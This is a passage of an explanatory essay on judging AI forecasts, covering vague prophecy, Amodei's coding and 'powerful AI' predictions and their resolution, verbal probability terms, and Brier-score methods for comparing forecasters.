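# The Track Record of AI Forecasts: How Predictions About AI Have Been Checked, and Against What

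## Vague prophecies and checkable forecasts

An AI forecast is a claim about what artificial intelligence will be able to do, by when, or with what effect on the world. Researchers have published such claims since the 1950s. Company heads, survey panels, professional forecasters and scenario writers have added thousands more, and governments and investors plan around some of them. Establishing a track record means comparing these claims with events. The result depends heavily on who decides whether a claim came true and which other forecast it has to beat.

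### Verses that fit every event

Nostradamus, a sixteenth-century French physician, is the standard example of a forecaster whose predictions no event can refute. In *From Nostradamus To Fukuyama*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander describes Nostradamus's work as 942 obscure quatrains (four-line verses), undated and out of order. Nostradamus became famous in 1559, when King Henry II of France died ten days after a count's lance went through his visor at a joust. Admirers found a verse in which a young lion overcomes an older one and pierces his eyes through a golden cage. The count was slightly younger than the king, but the story that both men had lions on their shields is false, and Alexander found no evidence that the king's helmet was golden.

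Nostradamus wrote a great many verses, so every event has many chances to match one. He left out dates, so people can keep waiting for any verse to come true. He also kept the wording loose. In one quatrain, two cities suffer scourges of a kind never seen before, which fits the atomic bombs fairly well. The next quatrain has a child born with two teeth, trees stripped bare and a new king issuing an edict, and it gave Alexander the impression of a man saying random things, some of which match events by luck. The misses don't hurt Nostradamus's reputation, because people retell only the matches.

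Translators can also make a vague prophecy look accurate. In one quatrain, the French word *pasteur*, meaning "pastor", can be read as the name of Louis Pasteur. The verse then seems to predict a discoverer whom people will celebrate almost as a god and later dishonour, and a historian did accuse Pasteur of plagiarism in 1995. The French of another verse reads roughly "burnt by fire in 23 the 6". A fanciful translator worked this out as 20 × 3 + 6 and took the answer for a year, so the English version has London burning in '66, which looks like the Great Fire of 1666. The commentators whom Alexander consulted think the line refers to 23 Protestants burned in groups of six during Nostradamus's lifetime.

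A calculation with invented numbers shows how a large collection of verses can seem to fit events without any foresight. Suppose that each of the 942 quatrains has a 1 in 500 chance of seeming to fit a given famous event, independently of the others. The chance that none of them fits is then (499/500)^942, or about 15%, so the chance that at least one fits is about 85%. If each quatrain's chance is only 1 in 5,000, the chance of a match for a single event falls to about 17%, but admirers who have twenty events to choose from still have about a 98% chance of finding at least one match.

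A reading published before the event would be more impressive. Alexander remembers only one, from a 1970s almanac he read as a child. The almanac quoted a verse about the way of life of Thomas More giving way without a war in a land of cold winds, and took it to mean that Soviet communism would fall peacefully. The prediction was right, but when Alexander looked for the verse again, it was not among Nostradamus's 942 quatrains; somebody had made it up.

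### The forecaster whom every event refutes

In *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy was the last form of government people would need and that the world would gradually adopt it. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the prediction "maybe a C-", noting that no very compelling rival to liberal democracy has appeared, but that China has combined autocracy with prosperity better than expected and some democracies have become less democratic. Other commentators have been far harsher, declaring Fukuyama refuted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, again when Russia invaded Ukraine, and at most crises in between.

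News coverage puts forecasts of little change at an unfair disadvantage, because it reports upheavals but not the uneventful days on which such forecasts gradually come true. It would take a study spanning decades to show that upheavals were getting rarer, and few people wait for one before judging the forecast.

Alexander applies this to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of claims about AI, whom people take to be saying that AI will not make huge advances soon. Suppose, he writes, that people predict 50 enormous advances for the next ten years and only one happens. Marcus would deserve credit, but people would mock him about the one, and if he pointed to the other 49, they would say he was making excuses. If Marcus is also right that the media successfully exaggerate AI, they will keep doing so, and every exaggerated story will look like more evidence against him. This is a thought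 experiment, not an assessment of Marcus's actual record. Alexander himself expected many huge advances.

### What makes a forecast checkable

Alexander's advice to forecasters is mostly defensive, but one piece of it suggests a remedy for vague predictions. He warns against predicting that some extreme thing will not happen, because opponents will stretch the word for it until it covers something that did. Instead of predicting that Britain will not commit genocide, a forecaster would do better to predict that its government will not violently kill tens of thousands of its own population. The same advice is useful for AI, where people argue about whether a chatbot is "intelligent".

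A checkable forecast needs a date, because an undated forecast that hasn't come true can always be called "early". It needs an outcome defined clearly enough that an enthusiast and a sceptic would agree on whether it happened. It also needs a probability, because otherwise a forecaster who thought an event barely more likely than not gets the same credit as one who was nearly certain. Without probabilities, nobody can test a forecaster's calibration, which is whether the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

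Someone also has to decide whether the forecast came true, preferably a person or a published source named beforehand. Forecasters call this step resolution, and a question is resolved once a judge has settled it by rules fixed in advance. Finally, there has to be a full list of the forecasts, drawn up before anyone knows the outcomes, with the misses left in. The list protects against both kinds of unfairness because readers can see the famous verses of Nostradamus among the hundreds that nobody quotes, and Marcus's one imagined failure next to his 49 successes.

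Few public statements about AI have all of this. Even a statement with a date and a percentage can be hard to settle.

### Ninety per cent of whose code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, answered a question about jobs at a public event. He thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

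He did not say whose code he meant (Anthropic's, the software industry's or the world's), which lines would count, or who would count them. He also gave no probability, although a few minutes earlier he had put "maybe 70 or 80 percent" on a much broader claim about AI. So when the deadline passed, people who disagreed about the outcome were often judging different claims.

The trade press took the prediction as a claim about software development in general. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* judged after six months that it had not quite come true. ITPro also paraphrased the prediction as covering 90% of the code that developers had *previously* produced. That is a different and more demanding claim, because AI could not reach 90% by adding new code on top of the old.

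Amodei disagreed. In the autumn of 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it held on many teams, but "not uniformly". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, is the most careful attempt to resolve the forecast. It charitably takes the forecast to be about Anthropic alone and counts lines "merged" into a shared code base that colleagues use or that the company might deploy. By that count, Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote roughly 50% of the code seven months after the forecast, and near 90% on some teams. If one also counts every script that somebody ran once and threw away, the share was probably closer to 90%. These estimates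 came from public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff. Redwood Research had no series of measurements to work from, and asked Anthropic to publish one with its method.

In *Dario Amodei*, Patel's podcast interview of early 2026, Amodei said that the 90% he had forecast had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic, but called it "a very weak criterion". He thought people had misheard him as saying that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. He set out a scale with four steps: AI writes 90% of the lines of code, AI writes all of them, AI does 90% of an engineer's whole tasks (setting up computers, testing, writing memos), and demand for engineers falls by 90%.

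Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the original remark a year later. The blogger had saved the date expecting to mock the remark, but concluded that perhaps 90% or more of all lines written that day did come from AI, because people were using AI to make software that nobody would otherwise have written. This is an impression unsupported by data, but it raises a good point about the denominator, the total amount of code written. If a firm's programmers keep writing 1,000 lines a week while AI tools add 9,000 lines of small programs that the firm would never have paid for, AI writes 90% of the code without replacing any of the programmers' work.

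Redwood Research's rule would count those extra lines if a human employee might have written something similar, but ITPro's wording would exclude them. Both choices are reasonable, so somebody has to pick one beforehand. A version that could have resolved cleanly might read: "In September 2025, AI will have written at least 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's main code bases, by a count that Anthropic publishes; probability 65%." The 65% is Redwood Research's interpretation of how much confidence "three to six months" expresses about the six-month mark. By this standard, the forecast looks wrong on the evidence at the time, though perhaps by months rather than years, since Redwood Research guessed that the real figure would be nine to fifteen months.

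### Turning "powerful AI" into a claim that can fail

Anthropic also made a much larger forecast that month. In recommendations to the White House's science and technology office, it said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Redwood Research's late 2025 post *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means Anthropic's "powerful AI") is mostly about what would show this forecast to be false.

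"Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is hard to observe, so the post instead lists work that powerful AI could take over. It could do all or virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least as fast as people do it now. In most scientific fields, it could do the research work that people can do remotely, at any given company. It could also do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do from a computer. The test is whether AI could do this work, even if companies haven't deployed it and there aren't enough computer chips to do all those jobs at once.

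"Early 2027" most naturally means the first third of the year, but Redwood Research allows the first half, and counts the forecast as clearly false if AI systems are obviously incapable of any of these things at the start of July 2027. It considers the automation of AI research the easiest part to judge, at least for people who work at the AI companies, because the effect would take longer to appear in the wider economy. Redwood Research gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

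The post also works backwards from March 2027 to set intermediate milestones, so that the forecast can be checked before the deadline. In this timeline, AI makes research engineers at an AI company 1.8 times as productive by March 2026, almost three times by June and about five times by September. Anthropic never published these milestones. Redwood Research built them by compressing another published scenario, so a miss in June 2026 would count against its reconstruction as well as against Anthropic. Redwood Research also concedes that judging how much AI speeds up an engineer may be tricky in practice.

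The wording gave little indication of how probable the forecast was meant to be. The "we expect" sentence comes from Anthropic's blog post about its recommendations, but the document it submitted says that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The Amodei essay that the blog post cites for its claim says only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. At the Council on Foreign Relations that same month, Amodei gave two, three, "maybe four" years for systems as intelligent as Nobel winners, a range that extends to 2029. A reader could reasonably take these statements as anything from a real possibility to a firm prediction. Redwood Research settled on about 50%, and noted that well-calibrated 50% forecasts fail half the time, so one failure should not count for too much.

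### How likely is "likely"?

People read different odds into phrases like "we expect" and "could", which is an old problem in forecasting. In March 1951 American intelligence officials issued an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, describes the aftermath in *Words of Estimative Probability*. The head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the other man, who had read it as much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the text, and found that they had agreed on the wording with different odds in mind, from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

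Kent's remedy was a short table that assigned odds to phrases, from "almost certain" at 93%, give or take 6 points, through "probable" at 75%, give or take 12, to "almost certainly not" at 7%. He wanted "possible" used without odds or a modifying adjective. Some colleagues laughed, and others objected that the table gave language a bogus precision. Kent disparagingly called them "poets".

Later research has mostly supported him. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies and found that the average reading of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies. European guidelines for drug labels define a rare side effect as one with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports a quiz with over 5,000 volunteers, whose answers varied most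 for "realistic possibility", which British officials define as 40–50%. Official scales also differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% for the European food safety authority, 66–100% for the UN's climate panel and 60–90% for NATO.

Learning what each forecaster means by a word like "likely" might solve the problem if each person used such words consistently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that several reviews found that people do, while other studies dispute this because a word's meaning shifts with context. Language models have a similar problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 models on 11 such expressions, and "possible", which Kent wanted to keep free of odds, produced the most varied numbers.

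People interpret probability words more accurately when the numbers are printed beside them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people statements from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. They scored each answer by its overlap with the official range. For example, someone who reads "very unlikely" as 1–15% when the official meaning is 5–20% shares 10 points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone, and putting the official range in a linked table or a pop-up made little difference. Printing the range in brackets after the word raised the average to 66%, so people still misread the statements a fair amount even with the official meaning in front of them.

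The larger problem for checking forecasts is that those made with vague words like "may" can't be scored. *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, from the forecasting firm Good Judgment, cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's example of a pundit who says that aliens "may" attack tomorrow and is right whatever happens.

Kent hoped that readers would take "we expect", the phrase Anthropic used, to mean roughly "probably", or around 75%. CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* surveyed intelligence analysts and the policy officials who read their work. The analysts most often read "expect" as 80%, and 64% of them came within ten points of that. They most often read "could" as 50%. Intelligence analysts are not the audience for an AI company's policy paper, so the survey doesn't settle how to read Anthropic's phrase. It does suggest that Redwood Research's 50% was generous to Anthropic, since an event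 that fails to happen counts more heavily against a forecast of 80% than against one of 50%.

### What a forecast has to beat

A forecast can meet all these conditions and come true without showing any skill. Anyone can correctly predict that the sun will rise, and a person who answered "no" to every question without reading it would get Marcus's imagined score of 49 out of 50. To show skill, a forecaster has to do better than a baseline, which is another forecast of the same events, and each kind of baseline tests something different.

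| Baseline | What it forecasts | What one learns if a forecaster beats it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Equal odds for every outcome | The forecaster knows something |
| No-change rule | The present state or value persists | The forecaster can tell when change is coming |
| Trend extrapolation | The recent rate of change continues | Judgement adds something to a ruler and a graph |
| The public | The typical answer of non-specialists | Knowledge or practice helps |
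| Domain experts | The answers of people who know the subject | This forecaster may be a better guide than a specialist |
| Crowd median | The middle answer of many forecasters | This one person is worth following over the group |

Most comparisons in AI forecasting use experts as the baseline, partly because earlier research did. Tetlock became known for testing the predictions of political experts, and later tournaments on AI adopted his design, often comparing experts with "superforecasters", people picked for their top record in earlier forecasting contests. Experts are also convenient because they can give a number for any question. A trend line needs a series of past measurements, which many questions about AI lack because the test is only a few months old or the event (a new law, a first accident of some kind) has never happened. Ministers and journalists would ask experts anyway,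 so it is useful to know whether anyone else does better.

Expert forecasts can still be a weak standard for judging other forecasts. Suppose experts give a 60% chance that an AI law will pass within the year, a rival forecaster gives 40%, and the law does not pass. The rival did better than the experts, but both did worse than a no-change rule that put the chance at 5%. A study that compared only the rival and the experts would make the rival look skilled, even though a mechanical rule was more accurate. Experts may also lack relevant knowledge outside their own field. A researcher who builds language models knows a great deal about the next model, but may know no more than a well-read outsider about how fast hospitals will buy it.

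## How probability forecasts are scored

Comparing a forecaster with experts, or with a rule that predicts no change, requires a score calculated from the probabilities and outcomes. The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of predictions that came true. Meteorologists discovered in the 1880s that it can be badly misleading, and much of the theory that people now apply to AI forecasts comes from weather forecasting.

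### Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether tornadoes would strike each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the results. Finley predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He predicted no tornado 2,703 times and was wrong 23 times. In total, 2,708 of his 2,803 forecasts were correct, or 96.6%. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

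Finley had some skill, since tornadoes followed 28% of his warnings and less than 1% of his all-clears. The hit rate hid this because tornadoes were so rare that easy "no" forecasts far outnumbered the rest. Within months, critics had proposed three replacements, on which 1 was perfect and 0 was no better than luck. The critics agreed that the hit rate was the wrong measure, but their replacements rated Finley quite differently. Gilbert's measure gave him 0.22, the philosopher C. S. Peirce's gave him 0.52 and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle's gave him 0.14.

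The hit rate works even worse for probabilities. Scorers first have to turn each probability into a yes or a no, usually by counting anything above 50% as a yes, which discards the forecaster's confidence. It also discourages useful warnings. A forecaster who thought a tornado had a 30% chance of striking a district, about 16 times the usual rate, would get the best expected hit rate by predicting "no tornado".

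### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that forecasters could not play. He complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to work out the weather. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) he proposed averaging the squared gaps between probabilities and outcomes. For yes-or-no questions, write p for the stated probability and x for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is then

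Brier score = average of (p − x)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25, and being certain and wrong every time gives a score of 1.

Brier himself added up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", which doubles all these numbers, and some researchers still do. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, use the doubled version, on which always saying 50% earns 0.5. It is worth checking the scale before comparing two published scores. (The Brier Index, which comes up later with AI forecasting systems, is another rescaling.)

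The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 70% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and is deciding what probability to report. The table gives the score she should expect, given that belief, for each of four possible answers. It includes the linear score, which is the unsquared gap between the probability and the outcome.

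| She says | Brier (lower is better) | Logarithmic (lower is better) | Linear (lower is better) | Hit rate (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 70% |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 70% |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 | 70% |

She gets the best expected score by saying 70% under the Brier and logarithmic scores, but by claiming to be certain under the linear score. Her expected hit rate is the same for all four answers.

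If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, her expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q. Her expected logarithmic score is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope is zero where q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), and the curve rises on either side, so the minimum is also at p = q. Her expected linear score is q + p(1 − 2q), a straight line in p, so the best report is always 0 or 1 unless q is exactly one half. Jolliffe and Stephenson compare all three scores in this way in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*.

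Statisticians call a score "strictly proper" if a forecaster gets the best expected result only by stating her true belief. According to Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), the idea goes back at least to 1952 and the name to 1968. There are infinitely many such scores. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces how they were characterised, from McCarthy's 1956 result for questions with finitely many possible answers to Gneiting and Raftery's general version. Gneiting and Raftery showed that each strictly proper score corresponds to a bowl-shaped (strictly convex) function.

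Two strictly proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose 50 events all happen. One forecaster gave each a probability of 85%, while another gave 49 of them 99% and the last 1 in 10,000. The second forecaster has the better Brier score (0.020 against 0.0225) but the worse logarithmic score (0.19 against 0.16), because the Brier penalty for a single forecast cannot exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Which score is fairer depends on how much harm comes from dismissing an event that then happens. For forecasts about catastrophic accidents, the logarithmic score seems closer to what people care about, though a single careless 0% for an event that happens makes the average penalty infinite, however good the other forecasts are.

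### Calibration, discrimination and uncertainty

A single average doesn't show what a forecaster is good at. In 1973 Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who later wrote the history of the Finley affair, showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, write the split as

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

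The calculation starts by grouping forecasts that state the same probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all the forecasts. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall share of events that happened, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus that share. It depends only on the questions, and is the score someone would get by stating the overall share every time.

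Suppose forecasters assign probabilities to ten events, three of which happen. Anna gives every event a 30% chance. Ben gives 75% to four events, three of which happen, and 5% to the other six, none of which happen. Carl swaps Ben's probabilities, giving 5% to the first four events and 75% to the other six.

| | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
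| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0.0015 | 0.135 | 0.21 | 0.0765 |
| Carl | 0.5335 | 0.135 | 0.21 | 0.6085 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated, since 30% of the events she gave 30% happened, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which three to prepare for. Ben's calibration is slightly worse, because he said 5% six times and none of those events happened, for a penalty of 0.6 × 0.05² = 0.0015. He gains far more from separating the likely events from the unlikely ones: 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.135.

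Carl gets the same discrimination score as Ben because Murphy's term measures only whether a forecaster sorted the events into groups with different outcomes. Carl did, but he gave the higher probabilities to the group in which fewer events happened, and this worsens his calibration score. Most forecasters don't make that error, so in practice people read the term as the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen.

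Brier's early table of 85 rain forecasts shows the difference between the two abilities. Rain fell about 7% of the time when the forecaster had given it a chance below 20%, and only half the time when the forecaster had given it 80% or more. The forecaster could tell wet days from dry ones, but was badly overconfident about rain. Such overconfidence is fairly easy to fix, because anyone who knows about it can adjust the numbers, whereas turning Anna's forecasts into Ben's would require knowing more about the events.

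Discrimination also seems to separate good forecasters from average ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein analysed 515 people from the Good Judgment Project, the geopolitical forecasting study that produced the first superforecasters. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves. The correlation between discrimination on one half and overall accuracy on the other had a magnitude of 0.57, compared with 0.36 for calibration. Most of these people were reasonably well calibrated, so the best forecasters couldn't stand out much on calibration.

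The results of the split depend on how the analyst groups the forecasts. Forecasters who use many different numbers rarely give the same one twice, so the analyst has to round, for example by treating everything between 10% and 20% as 15%. The estimates are also biased when there are few questions. Merkle and Hartman worry more about tournaments that mix topics, because the share of "yes" answers across questions about elections, epidemics and share prices, unlike the share of rainy days, depends partly on how the questions are phrased.

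Rewording the questions can change Anna's calibration and discrimination even if her beliefs stay the same. Suppose the organiser had reversed five of the seven questions that came out "no", asking "Will the law fail to pass?" instead of "Will the law pass?". Anna would now say 70% for those five and still say 30% for the rest. Her Brier score is still 0.21, but eight of the ten answers are now "yes", so the uncertainty falls to 0.16, her calibration error rises from 0 to 0.09, and her discrimination rises from 0 to 0.04. Merkle and Hartman's remedy is to recalculate the split many times with the answers grouped differently and take the average. If forecasts on a mixed set of AI questions are reported as "well calibrated", some of that may come from how the questions were worded.

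### Skill against a baseline

Whether 0.21 is a good Brier score depends on the questions. A skill score compares it with the score of a baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that matches the baseline, and negative for a worse one. Against a baseline forecast of 30% every time, Ben's skill is 1 − 0.0765/0.21, or 0.64, and Anna's is 0.

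Anna looks better against other baselines. Forecasting 50% for every question would have scored 0.25, giving her a skill of 0.16. If all ten questions asked whether something new would happen, always predicting no change would have meant forecasting 0% and scoring 0.30, giving her a skill of 0.30. A 30% baseline uses hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand that three of the ten events would happen. Brier thought forecasters deserved some credit for recognising that a period would be unusually wet, even if they couldn't say which days. If the baseline were 20%, based on earlier experience, Anna's skill would be about 0.05.

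Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that, for a wide class of scores, no strictly proper score can give the same result to every unskilled forecaster who gives the same probability every time, so there is always a choice about which unskilled forecaster to use as the baseline. They suggest either requiring forecasters to beat the best unskilled forecast, or dropping the word "skill" and comparing forecasters in pairs. Skill scores can also reintroduce a small incentive for forecasters to report probabilities they don't believe if the baseline is calculated from the outcomes of the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery note that for the Brier score this incentive shrinks as the number of forecasts grows, and it doesn't arise if the baseline comes from earlier data.

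Raw Brier scores are a poor way to compare forecasters who answered different questions. Suppose one forecaster answers questions about events that happen 2% of the time, says 2% to all of them, and scores 0.02. Another answers questions that come out "yes" half the time and scores 0.15. The first has a much better Brier score but no skill over the base rate, while the second has a skill of 0.40. Dividing by a baseline, as a skill score does, only partly solves the problem, because some questions are much harder than others with the same base rate. Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only for exactly the same set of situations.

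Forecasters in the same tournament often skip questions and answer at different times, which makes their scores harder to compare. The Good Judgment Project gave anyone who skipped a question the median score of their peers on it. Timing is also a problem. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, note that if a tournament averages each person's errors only from their first forecast onwards, people can improve their scores by waiting for more news. Filling in the missing days with the group's average doesn't fully prevent this, because the group also improves over time. They tested alternatives on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions, and recommend one that gives errors more weight the closer they are to the deadline, arguing that late mistakes are less excusable. That makes sense for picking talented people, but a government that has to decide on an AI policy a year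 ahead needs good early forecasts, so a better comparison for that purpose would take everyone's forecasts from the same early date.

### How many questions it takes

Ben's Brier score is 0.1335 better than Anna's, a very large gap by the standards of real tournaments, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The question-by-question differences between them have a standard deviation of about 0.27, so with ten questions a 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from roughly −0.06 to 0.32. Because the interval includes negative values, Ben might be a worse forecaster than Anna who was lucky on these questions.

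Real gaps are usually smaller. A gap of 0.02 is what someone would lose, on average, by being 14 percentage points away from the right probability on every question. Suppose the differences between two forecasters have a standard deviation of 0.2 from question to question. The number of independent questions needed to detect the gap is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 785

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a study of two equally good forecasters would wrongly find a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the study would detect a real gap of this size four times in five. Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed. By the same formula, a tournament with 100 questions can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.056 or more.

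*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of calculation for comparing language models on tests, where the statistics are the same. It also recommends subtracting the two scores on each question and averaging the differences, instead of comparing two separate averages. Subtracting removes the variation that both forecasters share, such as when a question is hard for everyone. If their scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.8, this reduces the variance of the gap by 80%, so a study needs only a fifth as many questions. The figure of 785 questions already assumes this method, so a study that compared separate averages would usually need more.

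*Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, from the public forecasting platform Metaculus, uses a simulation to show how much luck affects comparisons between forecasters. The simulation drew 1,000 events with known probabilities, gave one imaginary forecaster those exact probabilities, and gave others the same probabilities with random errors added. It repeated this 1,000 times. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in ability produced a statistically significant difference in scores less than half the time. In a contest of 50 questions, the forecaster with the largest errors beat the perfect one about 8% of the time. A forecaster with half that level of noise, whose forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. Nobody in a real contest knows the true probabilities, so real opponents are closer in ability and luck matters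 even more.

Forecasters' ranks persist to some extent. In Good Judgment Project tournaments, where seasons lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions, Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between a person's rank in one season and in the next. Last season's winner is therefore likely to be above average again but unlikely to win again.

### Questions that move together

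All these calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI mostly aren't. If researchers find a better training method, scores on tests of mathematics, programming and science may all jump in the same year. A forecaster who expected fast progress will then beat a cautious one on every test, but those wins all come from one correct judgment.

If there are n questions, and the differences between two forecasters' scores have an average correlation of r from one question to another, the effective number of independent questions is

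n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. When the differences are independent, this variance is inversely proportional to n. When they have correlation r, it is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, so the study is only as informative as a smaller one with independent questions. The XPT, a 2022 tournament discussed in a later section, had four benchmarks. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent questions. The 0.5 is an assumption, but the correlation would have to be very low for four benchmarks to be a serious test.

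Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand benchmarks would count as fewer than two independent questions. Even with a correlation of 0.05, 785 questions count as about 20. Organisers gain much more by adding unrelated topics. If a tournament has five questions on each of 40 topics, with a correlation of 0.5 within topics and none between them, its 200 questions count as about 67.

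Miller measured the effect in tests of Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the margin of error about three times as large, so the questions provided roughly as much information as a thousand independent ones. In *ForecastBench* (2024), which tests AI systems as forecasters, the researchers treated questions as independent and acknowledged that this might make them too confident about which systems differ. They took some reassurance from the variety of their topics, which a tournament only about AI would lack.

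### What a score leaves out

Whoever chooses the questions strongly influences the scores. If Anna and Ben answered 40 more questions in addition to their original ten, all about events that obviously won't happen, and both said 1% each time, Anna's Brier score would drop from 0.21 to 0.042 and Ben's from 0.0765 to 0.015. Both would look excellent, and the gap between them would shrink to a fifth of its size. An organiser can also favour one kind of forecaster unintentionally. Questions about benchmarks that companies like to advertise tend to suit people who expect rapid progress, while questions about new laws or the replacement of whole professions within a year tend to suit people who say "no" to everything. A good score on one set is therefore weak evidence of how someone would score on the other.

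Forecasts of rare events are also hard to tell apart, because even a large relative difference between two small probabilities barely changes the Brier score. Suppose some kind of AI accident has a 1% chance of happening in each of many independent cases, and one forecaster correctly says 1% while another says 2%. Their expected Brier scores differ by 0.0001, and by the same formula as before it would take about 3,100 cases to tell them apart reliably. Yet a doubling of the risk matters a lot to anyone buying insurance or deciding how much to spend on prevention. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster more heavily for dismissing something that happens, but it is still limited by how few accidents there are to learn from.

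A question such as "Will this happen by the end of 2030?" can resolve "yes" early but can't resolve "no" until the deadline, so scoring only the resolved questions before then counts only the "yes" answers. Suppose Anna gives a 30% chance to each of ten such questions and a rival gives 90%. If one of the ten events has happened by the end of 2027, scoring that question alone gives Anna 0.49 and her rival 0.01. If three have happened by the end of 2030, scoring all ten gives Anna 0.21 and her rival 0.57. The fair method is to wait for the deadline, or at least to leave out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, including those already resolved "yes".

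Forecasts about the end of the century can't be scored for decades, and a correct forecast of human extinction could never be scored. Researchers have a partial substitute called a proxy score, which measures how close a person's forecasts are to the crowd's consensus instead of to the outcome. Among Atanasov and Himmelstein's 515 forecasters, proxy scores on one half of the questions had a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy on the other half. But those were geopolitical questions that lasted about three months on average, and the consensus was usually sensible. If the consensus about how fast AI will develop is wrong, proxy scores will penalize forecasters for correctly disagreeing with it.

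## Technology forecasts scored decades later

Forecasts made in the 2020s about 2060 cannot be checked yet, so several researchers have graded older technology forecasts, such as those made in the 1960s about the year 2000. Published hit rates run from below 10% to almost 90%, partly because some forecasters were better than others and partly because the graders counted different things as a hit.

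### The "Big Three" of science fiction

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out to test the common view that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. He asked the group Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he picked because they are known as the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. They became famous for entertaining stories, so choosing them doesn't favour people who happened to predict well. Arb ignored the stories and searched for predictions in 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction.

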